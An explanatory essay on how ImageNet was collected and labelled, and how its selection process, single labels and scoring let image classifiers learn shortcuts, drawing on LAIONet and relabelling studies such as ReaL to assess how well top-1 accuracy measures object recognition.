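# How ImageNet's construction biases it, and how well it measures object recognition

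## How ImageNet was built and what it is meant to measure

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers train and compare image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. The version in general use has 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs, in 1,000 classes such as "whippet" and "strawberry". The training photographs are a subset of a larger database, which held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. "ImageNet" alone means the 1,000-class set, and "full ImageNet" means the larger database.

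A group around the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, presented ImageNet in 2009. From 2010 the group ran a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, on a selection of 1,000 classes. In 2012 a team called SuperVision won it with a large convolutional neural network, a model that learns visual features from pixels instead of using hand-designed ones, and such networks soon replaced the older methods. The class list has not changed since 2012. The contest ended in 2017, but researchers still use the dataset. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2025) call it a "gold standard" for evaluating models, though they list wrong labels and overlapping classes among its problems.

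### The task and the score

Each photograph in ImageNet carries one label, and a classifier has to find it among the 1,000. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the classifier's single best guess equals the label. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient: the classifier returns five guesses, and the photograph counts as correct if any of them equals the label. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' own account of the dataset and the contest, write the error as

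error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

where N is the number of photographs, Cᵢ is the label of photograph i, cᵢⱼ is the classifier's j-th guess for it, and d is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. With j running from 1 to 5 this is the top-5 error, and with the first guess alone it is the top-1 error. The difference can be large. In 2010 the best entry was wrong on 28% of the test photographs with five guesses and on 47% with one.

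The organisers allowed five guesses partly because the images were incompletely labelled, according to Berg, Li and Deng (2010) in their slides on the first contest, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a classifier cannot tell which of the two fruits the label names. Later research mostly quotes top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess and so makes no allowance for incomplete labels.

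ImageNet's organisers never released the test labels, but anyone can download the validation labels and score a model on them. Most papers therefore report validation accuracy, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the collection process years later to make a new test set. Researchers also commonly tune their models on the same 50,000 validation photographs.

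The organisers' goal for classifiers was broader than any of these scores. They wrote on the ImageNet (2010) contest page that the goal was to "estimate the content of photographs for the purpose of retrieval and automatic annotation", though they limited the first year to identifying "the main objects". They had in mind collections of millions or billions of pictures that people need to index and search. Berg and colleagues told the entrants that categorisation "is not the end goal" and should supply information for other tasks, so they thought the oddities of the class list might not matter much.

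ImageNet stands for the wider task of object recognition, which means naming the objects in an ordinary picture, wherever and however somebody took it. An ordinary picture may contain several objects, or none from ImageNet's list of 1,000, and its main object may be small or half hidden. Unlike every picture in ImageNet, it was not found by typing the object's name into a search engine.

### From a word to a labelled picture

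The builders started from WordNet, a database of English with around 80,000 noun concepts, each represented by a set of synonyms. WordNet arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, so "husky" is below "working dog", which is below "dog". For the first contest, the organisers picked classes at random from the concepts then in the full ImageNet and removed the obscure ones by hand. No class may be above another in the hierarchy, so the list cannot contain both "dog" and "whippet". In 2011 the organisers changed 321 classes, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that are hard to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds.

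*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the paper that introduced the database, describes how the builders found its pictures. They sent the synonyms for each concept to several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they added more queries. If a word from a parent concept also appeared in WordNet's definition of the class, they appended it to the query. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian as well, searching for German shepherds as "ovejero alemán" and "pastore tedesco". After removing duplicates, they had an average of over 10,000 candidate pictures per concept. Only about 10% of image search results at the time matched the query, so most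 of the candidates were useless.

Each picture's proposed label was the class whose query had retrieved it, and people then accepted or rejected that label. The builders hired over 49,000 workers from 167 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidates for one class, with the definition, a link to Wikipedia and the instruction "Click on the good images", and judged whether each picture contained an object of that class. They were told to accept pictures regardless of clutter, partly hidden objects or the number of objects, but to leave out drawings and paintings. Nobody asked them what else was in the picture, whether the proposed object was the main one, or whether another of the 1,000 names would suit it better.

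Workers disagree, especially over fine distinctions. When six of them judged three pictures for "Burmese cat", all six accepted one picture but split three to three over another. The builders therefore collected several votes on each picture and let the number vary by class. At least ten workers voted on each picture in an initial sample from every class. From those votes, the builders estimated how likely a picture was to be a good example of its class, given the yeses and noes it had received. Two yeses and no noes meant a probability of 97% for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat". For the remaining pictures, workers kept voting until the probability reached a preset threshold. Requiring a convincing majority also affected which kinds of picture got into the dataset.

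The training photographs came directly from the full ImageNet. The organisers collected new photographs for the validation and test sets using the same strategy, and divided them randomly between the two.

### How much of ImageNet comes from Flickr

Flickr is a photo-sharing site whose members choose what to photograph and upload. If most of ImageNet came from Flickr, the dataset would reflect that community's habits. Accounts differ on how much of it did. The organisers wrote "flickr and other search engines" in 2010 and again on the ImageNet (2012) contest page for the version now in use. The ImageNet (2009) conference poster lists the engines as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr.

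Later papers often mention only Flickr as the source of ImageNet's photographs. Recht and colleagues do so in their main text, but in an appendix they write that the training photographs come from several search engines and the validation photographs "almost entirely" from Flickr, citing a personal communication from Alex Berg, one of the organisers. In *The Ghost Stays in the Picture, Part 2*, an essay for the Flickr Foundation, Salvaggio (2024) reports that nearly half of the photographs in full ImageNet had Flickr addresses, a rough figure credited to the researcher Nicolas Malevé. The share among the 1.28 million training photographs could be higher or lower.

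So a model probably trains on a mixture of sources and is then tested on pictures drawn almost wholly from one of them. This is a mild case of distribution shift, a difference between training and evaluation pictures, which Kisel and colleagues count among ImageNet's flaws. The shift seems to affect the score only slightly. Recht and colleagues held out five sets of 50,000 training photographs in turn, replaced each set with the validation photographs, and retrained ResNet-50, a standard network. Its top-5 accuracy on the held-out photographs was between 92.55% and 92.62%, compared with 92.5% on the original validation set. The experiment covers only one network and one measure, but a serious mismatch between the training and validation photographs should have shown up in it.

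### Labels, classes and object size

Each picture has only one label because labelling every object would have taken far more effort. When the organisers later wanted complete labels for a separate object detection contest, they calculated that asking about each of 200 classes in 60,000 pictures would take 80 times as much effort as checking one class in each of 150,000. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million pictures, so labelling it completely in this way would take even more effort. With only one label per picture, a classifier that correctly names a different object in the picture gets a top-1 error.

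Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, which the organisers included to test fine distinctions. Dogs therefore make up 12% of the validation set, or 6,000 photographs. Top-1 accuracy penalises confusing two breeds as much as confusing a dog with a container ship. Before 2012 the contest had a second measure of error that penalised confusing two breeds less. Russakovsky and colleagues found that it ranked the entries in the same order as the simpler measures, and the organisers dropped it in the same year that they added the breeds.

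The validation set has 50 photographs per class, and class sizes in the training set are nearly equal, ranging from 732 to 1,300. Whippets therefore count as much toward the score as strawberries, though few people photograph the two equally often.

Objects in ImageNet are also large. In the average class the object fills 35.8% of the picture, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an earlier benchmark with 20 classes. Russakovsky and colleagues reply that the 537 ImageNet classes with the smallest objects also average 24.1%, so much of the dataset is no easier than PASCAL VOC in this respect. That is fair, but the usual score averages over all 1,000 classes. The organisers did not regard these photographs as typical scenes. For the validation and test sets of the detection contest, they removed pictures in which the object filled more than half the frame, because these were unlikely to contain anything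 else of interest, and searched Flickr for busier ones with queries like "Australian zoo" and "kitchenette".

### What the builders' quality check tested

The builders reported a precision of 99.7%, where precision is the share of accepted pictures that contain an object of the labelled class. Deng and colleagues first reported this figure for full ImageNet in their 2009 paper, after sampling 80 concepts at every depth of the mammal and vehicle branches and having an independent group verify each picture. Russakovsky and colleagues then checked 1,500 test photographs from the 1,000-class set by hand and found 5 errors, which also gives 99.7%. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could be anywhere between about 0.1% and 0.8%.

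Both checks repeated the workers' question of whether the labelled object was in the picture. The checkers did not list the other objects, judge whether the label named the main one, or count the good pictures that workers had rejected. A photograph of a strawberry beside an apple would pass under either name. The 99.7% figure could therefore be right even if many sensible answers were counted as wrong under top-1 accuracy. Later studies have also disputed the figure itself. *Bugs in the Data* estimates that 12% of the validation photographs in the wild-animal classes are wrongly labelled.

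### The object and its surroundings

A model can label an image correctly without relying on the part that shows the object. In 2011 the organisers therefore introduced a localisation task, in which an entry had to name the object and draw a box around it. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the task was meant to test whether algorithms learn "the appearance of the target object itself rather than its image context". An answer counts as correct only if the name matches and the area shared by the drawn box and the true box is more than half of the total area they cover.

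Requiring a box is a stricter test, but a system that can find the object may still rely partly on the surroundings to name it. The winning team in 2012, for instance, used a regression model trained specifically to predict boxes. The classification score, which doesn't require boxes, attracted most of the attention and became the standard measure.

Suppose that nearly every photograph labelled "kettle" shows a kettle on a kitchen hob. The background is everything outside the kettle, such as the tiles and the worktop; "context" is broader and also includes other objects, such as the hob or a pan. A model could learn to output "kettle" whenever it detects a hob. The hob is then a shortcut, or spurious cue, because it predicts the label in the dataset but is not part of the object, and it may fail elsewhere, for example on a kettle in a shop window or at a campsite. It is still useful evidence,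 because kettles do stand on hobs in real kitchens. How much harm the shortcut does depends on how often the pictures people want to label differ from those in the dataset.

Benchmark-task alignment is how closely performance on a benchmark matches performance on the task it stands for. In the kettle example it would be poor, because a model could raise its score by getting better at recognising hobs without recognising any more kettles. For ImageNet as a whole, alignment with object recognition depends on how much of models' accuracy comes from cues like the hob. It also depends on whether higher-scoring models do better on photographs that were not found by searching for an object's name and then selected by vote.

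## Why selection and scoring produce shortcuts

A classifier trained on ImageNet receives pictures and labels, with no indication of which pixels belong to the object. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the correct labels. A cue that helps to predict the label "kettle" lowers the loss, whether it comes from the kettle or the hob underneath.

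Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put this formally. They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number, and write the label y as +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the dataset. In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature that responds to hobs can meet this condition as easily as one that responds to spouts.

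The same researchers altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, until a standard classifier assigned each one to a chosen wrong class. They then labeled each photograph with that class, so the labels looked wrong to people. Yet a new classifier trained on these photographs reached good accuracy on the unaltered test set. It must have learned cues that people cannot see but that predict the real labels.

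### Two invented examples

Suppose a classifier has to tell kettles from watering cans. The two are equally common, and most kettles appear in kitchens and most watering cans in gardens. Suppose also that the photographs are poor. The object's shape points to the right class in 80% of them and the background does so in 90%, and within each class the two kinds of evidence go wrong independently. Then:

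- both are right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pictures;
- only the background is right in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%;
- only the object is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%;
- both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%.

When the two conflict, the background indicates the correct label more than twice as often as the object does. The highest-scoring rule therefore always follows the background, regardless of the object, and gets 72 + 18 = 90%. If someone then assigns backgrounds at random, this rule is right only half the time. A rule that uses only the object gets 80% with either set of backgrounds, but on the benchmark it scores ten points lower than the background rule. We call this the override example because the background overrides the object.

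Real photographs often give better evidence than that. Suppose instead that the object is clear in 70% of pictures, where it always gives the right answer, and too small or hidden to give any evidence in the rest. The background is again right in 90% of pictures. The best rule uses the object where it is clear and the background elsewhere, and gets 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 97%. With random backgrounds it gets 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 85%. A rule that ignores backgrounds also gets 85%, because it has to guess when the object is unclear, so using the background only in those pictures loses no accuracy even when backgrounds are random.

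| | Usual backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Object alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override example | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Fill-in example | 97% | 85% | 85% |

Accuracy falls in both examples, but only the override example leaves the classifier less accurate than if it had ignored the background. When accuracy falls on real photographs, telling the two cases apart requires knowing how accurate the classifier would be using the object alone.

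In both examples, the background gives information about the label that the object does not, but that information disappears once backgrounds are random. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature this way, though it is about choosing algorithms, not labelling pictures. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, and the override example also fits this pattern.

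### Why the validation score does not reveal a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location instead of shape.

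At least three rules solve the original task: going by shape, going by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three do equally well on test pictures made by the same process as the training pictures, so scores on those pictures can't show which rule a model learned. ImageNet's training and validation photographs were collected the same way, so a rule that depends on kitchens will do about as well in validation as in training.

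Geirhos and colleagues add that many of these opportunities for shortcuts come from nature rather than careless collection. Cows usually stand on grass, and networks trained on such pictures failed to recognise cows on a beach. Collecting more pictures in the same way does not help, since the new cows will mostly be on grass too.

### Why networks may prefer the easier cue

Both invented examples assume a classifier that weighs its evidence perfectly. Real networks can depart from this ideal in favour of the shortcut. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was less reliable but more available. Because the two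 were correlated, even the best possible classifier relied on the shortcut to some extent, so the researchers measured

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Networks preferred the less reliable cue when it was available enough. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more.

In pictures, a feature's availability depends partly on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, to classify the pictures. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle even if it was the less reliable cue. The researchers suggest that this may be why models use backgrounds instead of smaller objects. In the average ImageNet class, however, the background has not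 quite twice as many pixels as the object, so size alone would probably produce a weaker preference than in the experiment.

A network can learn a shortcut even when it adds no information. ImageNet may be close to this situation, since the people who accepted its pictures could usually recognise the object in them. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number was the label. Another was the shortcut, which was ten times as large as the first and agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. The rest were noise. In the test examples, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, though it could have got them all right by using the first number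 alone.

Many sets of weights classify the training examples perfectly, but standard training converges towards the smallest weights that get every example right by a fixed margin. Because the shortcut is large, a small weight on it is enough for most examples, and the model fits the exceptions by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens in their linear setting when the shortcut is strong and large enough, and they saw the same behaviour in neural networks. Loss functions that push all the margins towards the same value reduced this behaviour, so the training method is partly responsible, along with the data.

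*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a similar process during training. Once the model can classify most examples confidently using the shortcut, the loss on those examples is almost flat, so further training does little to make the model rely on the object.

### How voting narrows a class

The choice of pictures affects how well a shortcut works. Suppose half the candidate pictures for "kettle" are typical, showing a kettle on a hob, and half are atypical. If voters accept 90% of the typical pictures and 30% of the atypical ones, 45 typical and 15 atypical pictures remain from every 100 candidates, so 75% of the class is typical.

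This can happen even if every accepted picture really shows a kettle, and a precision check like the builders' would then find no errors. Stricter voting narrows the class further. If a picture needs two independent votes of this kind, 81% of the typical pictures and 9% of the untypical ones pass, and typical pictures make up 90% of the class.

This makes the hob a better cue. Suppose hobs also appear in 10% of the pictures of another, equally large class. Before the vote, 50 of every 60 pictures with a hob show a kettle, or 83%. After a single vote, 75 of every 85 do, or 88%. The real voters may well have had such a preference, since people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note. But typical pictures can also be alike in other ways, such as camera angle or object shape, and voting would favour those too.

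### Selecting by caption and selecting by eye

Shirali and Hardt (2025) turn this suspicion into a causal argument in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*. They draw two graphs in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Y is the class, X is the image, T is its accompanying text, and S is the decision to select the image.

- Selection by caption: Y → X, Y → T, T → S.
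- Selection by people who see the image: the same arrows, plus X → S.

Without an arrow from image to selection, the two are independent once the text is known:

p(X | T, S = 1) = p(X | T)

If people select pictures by reading only the captions, the ones they select with the caption "our new kettle" will look like the rest with that caption. Shirali and Hardt call the text an information bottleneck, because a short caption contains far less information than the picture. They argue that selecting by caption comes close to producing the ideal sample for a class y, which would follow p(X | Y = y), the full variety of pictures of that class. If people look at the picture before deciding, the selected images can differ from the ideal in any respect that affects the decision.

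ImageNet's builders showed the candidate images to workers, so the extra arrow certainly exists, but how much it matters needs testing. Shirali and Hardt also mention that the search engines may have used visual features to rank their results, which would be a second route.

### LAIONet

Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet from captions to find out what it would have looked like without voting. They started with LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images and accompanying texts from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2021. Selecting images whose text contained one of a class's WordNet names left 21 million. From these, they kept the images whose text was similar enough to the name and definition of the class. This second filter removes wrong meanings. For example, "puma" is a WordNet name for the cougar, but on the web it usually refers to a brand.

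They measured the similarity of texts with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, so that related items get similar lists. They then dropped pictures that matched several classes, were tagged as unsafe, or contained the written name of the class. The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes, which differ greatly in size.

Networks from four families, all trained on ImageNet, were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on the ImageNet validation set when every class counted equally. Most of the highly accurate models lost at least 10 points. Weighting the classes by their frequency in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

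Shirali and Hardt also compared pairs of images from the same class using CLIP embeddings. In almost two-thirds of the classes, the pairs from LAIONet were significantly less similar than those from ImageNet. Models struggled most in classes where LAIONet was more varied. This similarity measure does not separate varied backgrounds from other kinds of variety, but some failures are consistent with models using the background as a shortcut. Models had trouble recognizing the bolete, a mushroom, when it was in a frying pan or a girl's hand rather than in the woods.

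Some other failures occurred because a label covers different things in the two datasets. ImageNet's "grille" is a car grille and its "brass" is a memorial made of brass, while LAIONet includes any grille and any brass. Models also failed on statues and drawings of Egyptian cats. ImageNet excludes drawings by design, so part of its narrowness was deliberate. According to Shirali and Hardt, too few classes had such extreme drops in performance to affect the overall result much.

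### Checks on the explanation

LAIONet differs from ImageNet in source and period as well as in how its pictures were selected. Shirali and Hardt therefore looked for other signs that ImageNet's classes were narrower because the people selecting the images had seen them.

They first used ImageNet-V2, the new test set Recht and colleagues collected, which comes in three versions with different selection frequencies. Selection frequency is the share of crowd workers who say a picture contains an object of the class. The version with an average frequency of 0.73 was about as varied as LAIONet. As the average rose to 0.85 and then 0.93, the pictures became more alike and closer to ImageNet.

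The next two checks used ImageNet-Captions. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, made this dataset by tracing 463,622 ImageNet training photographs back to Flickr and recovering their titles, descriptions and tags. Shirali and Hardt reason that if text alone had decided the selection, each text should fit its class well. Most did, but for a substantial minority, at least 5% of the other concepts were a better match on average. This is weak evidence against selection by text alone, because Fang and colleagues found the class name somewhere in the text for 94% of the photographs, and that might have been enough for a search engine to return them. A long description can also mention the object once and be mostly about something else.

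For each of these texts, Shirali and Hardt then found the LAION image whose text was most similar. If selection had depended on the text alone, the two sets of images should have been about equally varied, but the LAION images were significantly more varied in almost 70% of the classes. However, the restored texts may be incomplete, and many had no close match in LAION. When the researchers required closer matches, the gap shrank but did not disappear. The comparison is also between Flickr photographs and pictures from the whole web, which may vary more even when the captions are identical.

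The final experiment avoids that problem by using only images from LAION. The researchers built four datasets of about the same size as LAIONet, each relying less on the text and more on how well CLIP matched the image itself to the class. The images became less varied at each step, until they were more alike than ImageNet's. Only the selection method changes in this experiment, and the same is nearly true of the versions of ImageNet-V2, so these two results support the explanation better than the caption comparisons do. However, CLIP may favor different images than crowd workers do.

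### Objections

LAION's creators had already filtered it with CLIP, discarding any image-text pair with a similarity below 0.3. LAIONet's pictures were therefore selected partly by image, so the graph for selection by caption does not strictly apply to them. Shirali and Hardt do not address this directly, but their last experiment suggests that filtering with CLIP makes pictures more alike. If so, LAION's filter would have reduced the difference between LAIONet and ImageNet, and an unfiltered source would show a larger one.

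The captions are also biased. Many are ALT texts, which website owners attach to images, and Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*, an essay on the larger LAION-5B, describes that dataset as shaped by search engines and commerce. A caption is also an imperfect bottleneck because some information about the picture gets through it, so LAIONet only approximates the full variety of each class. Wen, Zhao and colleagues varied the text threshold for LAIONet in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) and confirmed that a stricter threshold gives a narrower range of images.

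A second worry is that much of the measurement relied on CLIP. Shirali and Hardt compared similarity again using three other image models and got the same result or a stronger one. Those models were trained on full ImageNet, which may have led them to rate its pictures as alike, so they are not an ideal check. Shirali and Hardt also chose the captions using MPNet, a text-only model, instead of CLIP. That version has 831,000 images in 938 classes, and accuracy on it fell by 10 to 15 points.

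Models may also lose accuracy on LAIONet because its captions are wrong, which would make its labels wrong too. But keeping only the 50 best-matching texts per class still left accuracy 7 to 10 points lower. CLIP, choosing among the class names without any training on ImageNet's labels, differed in accuracy by 2% between LAIONet and ImageNet. Shirali and Hardt warn that CLIP may have an advantage on a dataset it helped select.

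*SELECT* (Feuer, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of ways to build training sets, roughly estimates the label error rate at 6% for ImageNet and 4% to 10% for an expanded version of LAIONet. If those figures are right, bad labels could explain up to four points of the fall in accuracy, which is most of it for the least affected models but less than half for those that lost 10 points or more.

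### Advice for building datasets

Shirali and Hardt advise selecting candidate images for a varied dataset by brief information, such as a short caption, rather than by the whole image. They do not propose LAIONet as a new benchmark or training set.

Some evidence supports valuing variety. Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's unusually steady accuracy on new kinds of pictures almost entirely to its more diverse training images rather than its use of language. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on more loosely selected versions of LAIONet were less affected by uneven class sizes.

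However, variety has a drawback. Feuer and colleagues trained identical networks on ImageNet and on other picture sets with the same classes. They tested the networks on the ImageNet validation set and on five sets of unusual or newly collected pictures.

| Training set | ImageNet validation | Average of the five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.9% | 33.4% |
| LAION, retrieved by similarity to ImageNet's images | 59.6% | 23.2% |
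| LAION, retrieved by class name | 55.7% | 26.0% |

Retrieval by name did better than retrieval by image on the five other sets and worse on ImageNet's own, as expected if its classes were more varied but less precise. ImageNet was still the best training set on both measures. The advice could still be right, because the set retrieved by name was smaller, had very uneven classes, and came from a search that also used CLIP. Feuer and colleagues found that classes with few pictures cause much of the drop in performance, and that larger classes contained more wrong labels. A dataset selected by caption would therefore need balancing and correcting before it could match ImageNet. People could correct the labels, but if they may also discard pictures, what they see will again influence the selection.

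## What people see when they relabel the pictures

ImageNet's builders asked crowd workers whether a picture contained one named object. Several groups of researchers have since re-examined the 50,000 validation photographs, asking what else is in the picture, which object is the main one, and which of the 1,000 names fits it best. Their results matter for judging how well top-1 accuracy measures object recognition, because a model can lose a point for naming something that is plainly in the picture or gain one for repeating a wrong label.

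### One picture, many acceptable names

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) relabelled 10,000 of the validation photographs, ten from each class. Nobody can keep 1,000 names in mind, so they first made a short list for each picture. They combined the ImageNet label with the top five guesses from each of ten models, ranging from the weak AlexNet to the much stronger EfficientNet-B7, which gave about 14 different names per picture.

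For each of these names, crowd workers then did the "contains" task, which asks the builders' original question. As in the original process, they ticked pictures in grids of 48. Nine workers judged each grid, and the share who ticked a picture was its selection frequency for that name. Each grid included at least five pictures that already had the name as their ImageNet label. The researchers discarded answers from workers who ticked too few of these.

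In the next task, called "classify", nine workers saw a single picture with its most plausible names side by side. They chose one name for each distinct object and said which object was the main one. The researchers skipped pictures for which workers had ticked the ImageNet label more than twice as often as any other name, as well as 150 pictures for which nobody had ticked it. That left 6,761.

In the "contains" task, workers selected another name at least as often as the ImageNet label for nearly 40% of the pictures, and at least half as often for more than 70%. They often accepted as many as ten names even when a picture showed a single object, but picked far fewer when they had to choose among the names. Someone who sees a small terrier and the name "Norfolk terrier" has little reason to say no unless "Norwich terrier" is also on the list.

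These shares could be slightly too high. ImageNet's builders kept a picture only if a convincing majority of votes supported its label. Some pictures passed by luck, so a second vote on the same label will tend to come out lower. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the analysis with only five of the nine workers, which should make this distortion worse, but the results hardly changed.

If workers accept several names for a picture, its label depends mostly on which search query returned it. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the search engines may have largely determined which pictures ended up in each class, because the workers could not correct the engines' mistakes.

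### Pictures with several objects

In 2,156 of the 10,000 pictures, annotators found objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Some classes often appear together, such as suit and tie, or space bar and keyboard. Models' top-1 accuracy was about ten percentage points lower on these pictures. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers measured multi-label accuracy, which counts a guess as correct if it matches any object the annotators found. In most of the extra top-1 errors, the model had named another object in the picture.

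The contest's organisers allowed five guesses partly because a picture can contain more than one object, but most of the wrong first guesses that top-5 accuracy counts as correct are mistakes of other kinds. When one of the more recent models guessed wrong first but matched the label with one of its other four guesses, its first guess named a different object in the picture in only about 20% of cases.

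For 650 of the 2,156 pictures, or 30%, most workers chose a main object other than the one the ImageNet label names. For example, a photograph labeled "pickelhaube", the spiked helmet of the old Prussian army, usually shows a soldier. Workers tend to say that the main object is his military uniform, but models still predict "pickelhaube".

On these 650 pictures, models matched the ImageNet label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues infer that models must rely on peculiarities of the dataset that people do not notice. In their example, a model has probably learned that uniforms are common in "pickelhaube" pictures while pickelhaubes are rare in "military uniform" pictures.

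### Does beating chance require a hidden cue?

We can test this inference with invented numbers. Suppose each class has 100 pictures, 80 of the "pickelhaube" pictures also show a uniform, and 5 of the "military uniform" pictures also show a pickelhaube. Then 85 pictures show both objects, and 80 of them (94%) are labelled "pickelhaube". A model that recognised both objects perfectly and used nothing else in the picture could learn from the training labels to choose "pickelhaube" whenever both appeared. It would be right on 94% of those pictures, compared with 50% if it chose between the two labels at random.

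A model that beats chance has therefore learned which of two visible objects is usually the ImageNet label. This doesn't show that the model relies on a shortcut, because the helmet is the labelled object itself. The uniform would be a shortcut if it led the model to answer "pickelhaube" when no helmet was present, but we can't test for that by measuring accuracy on pictures that contain both objects. Choosing the helmet as the label may not be specific to ImageNet either, because anyone who photographs a man in a spiked helmet is likely to mention the helmet.

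Classes whose objects are identical offer a better test of whether models exploit hidden traces of how each class was collected, because those traces would let models separate the classes. Tsipras and colleagues examined pairs that workers confused, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle". The instructions caused some of the confusion, since "maillot" appears in the names of two classes and the Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" overlapped. Models separated some of the confusing pairs well, probably because the search results for the two classes differed. On other pairs, even the best models had an accuracy below 40%, and none did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart.

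So when the objects didn't help tell a pair apart, models found few other cues to use. This is only modest evidence against hidden cues, because the researchers chose these pairs for their low accuracy. If a pair had a usable hidden cue, models would have separated it well and it wouldn't have been chosen.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) compares models, class by class, with an imagined oracle that knows every correct label for a picture and picks one at random. Pictures of desktop computers usually show a monitor and a keyboard too, so the oracle would match ImageNet's label "desktop computer" only 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models of 2020 matched that label 71.1% of the time. Across 253 classes with ambiguous labels, the best models generally did better than the oracle. Beyer and colleagues conclude that much of the progress on ImageNet came from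 exploiting biases in its labelling.

As with "pickelhaube", a model can beat the oracle by recognising every object and learning which one usually supplies the label. VGG-16, an older and much weaker network, had already learned some of this, and matched the label on 60.0% of "desktop computer" images. On "muzzle", VGG-16 scored 55%, the oracle 73.8% and the best model 100%. Some of the improvement between the two models could come from recognising muzzles better, but the part above 73.8% must include knowledge of which object ImageNet names.

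### What crowd workers can no longer detect

Tsipras and colleagues also asked workers to judge the models' predictions directly. For the best models, at least, workers said the predicted object was in the picture almost as often as they said this of the ImageNet label, and they chose it as the main object almost as often. The best model, EfficientNet-B7, had a top-1 accuracy of only 84.6%, so workers must have accepted many of the predictions that were scored as errors. Better models also made fewer blatant mistakes, which is a sign of real progress.

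The models' guesses were not necessarily as good as correct labels. The same workers accepted several names for one object, and their choice of main object matched the ImageNet label for only about 80% of the pictures, even though that label was always among the options. They also confused similar classes, such as dog breeds, more than the models did.

This limits how well crowd workers can judge further progress. If they accept both the right breed and a wrong one, their judgments don't change when a model learns to tell the breeds apart, or when it merely gets better at guessing ImageNet's label. Tsipras and colleagues therefore warn that non-expert judgments may no longer distinguish real improvement from a closer fit to the dataset. Annotators need more knowledge or more time to tell the difference.

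### ReaL, the relabelling of 2020

Beyer and colleagues produced new labels for the validation set, called "Reassessed Labels" (ReaL). They too used models to propose names, choosing six whose combined proposals covered 97% of the labels that five computer vision experts had given to 256 pictures. If all six models' predictions matched the ImageNet label, the researchers kept it without showing the picture to anyone. Five crowd workers judged each of the remaining 24,889 pictures, answering yes, no or maybe for up to eight names at a time.

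For animals, the researchers counted the ImageNet label as a sixth vote because it drew indirectly on expert websites. They kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and dropped the 3,163 pictures left with no label.

ReaL accuracy is a form of multi-label accuracy. The original ImageNet labels score 90.0% on it, and two models of the time, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored 90.5%. Each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

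Part of this slowdown occurs because models had less room to improve on ReaL. ResNet-152, near the middle of the range, scored 78.2% on the original labels and 84.8% on ReaL. A straight line from there to 100% on both would have a slope of 0.70. The measured slope of 0.51 is lower, which fits the view that some of the later gains on ImageNet came from matching its labels more closely.

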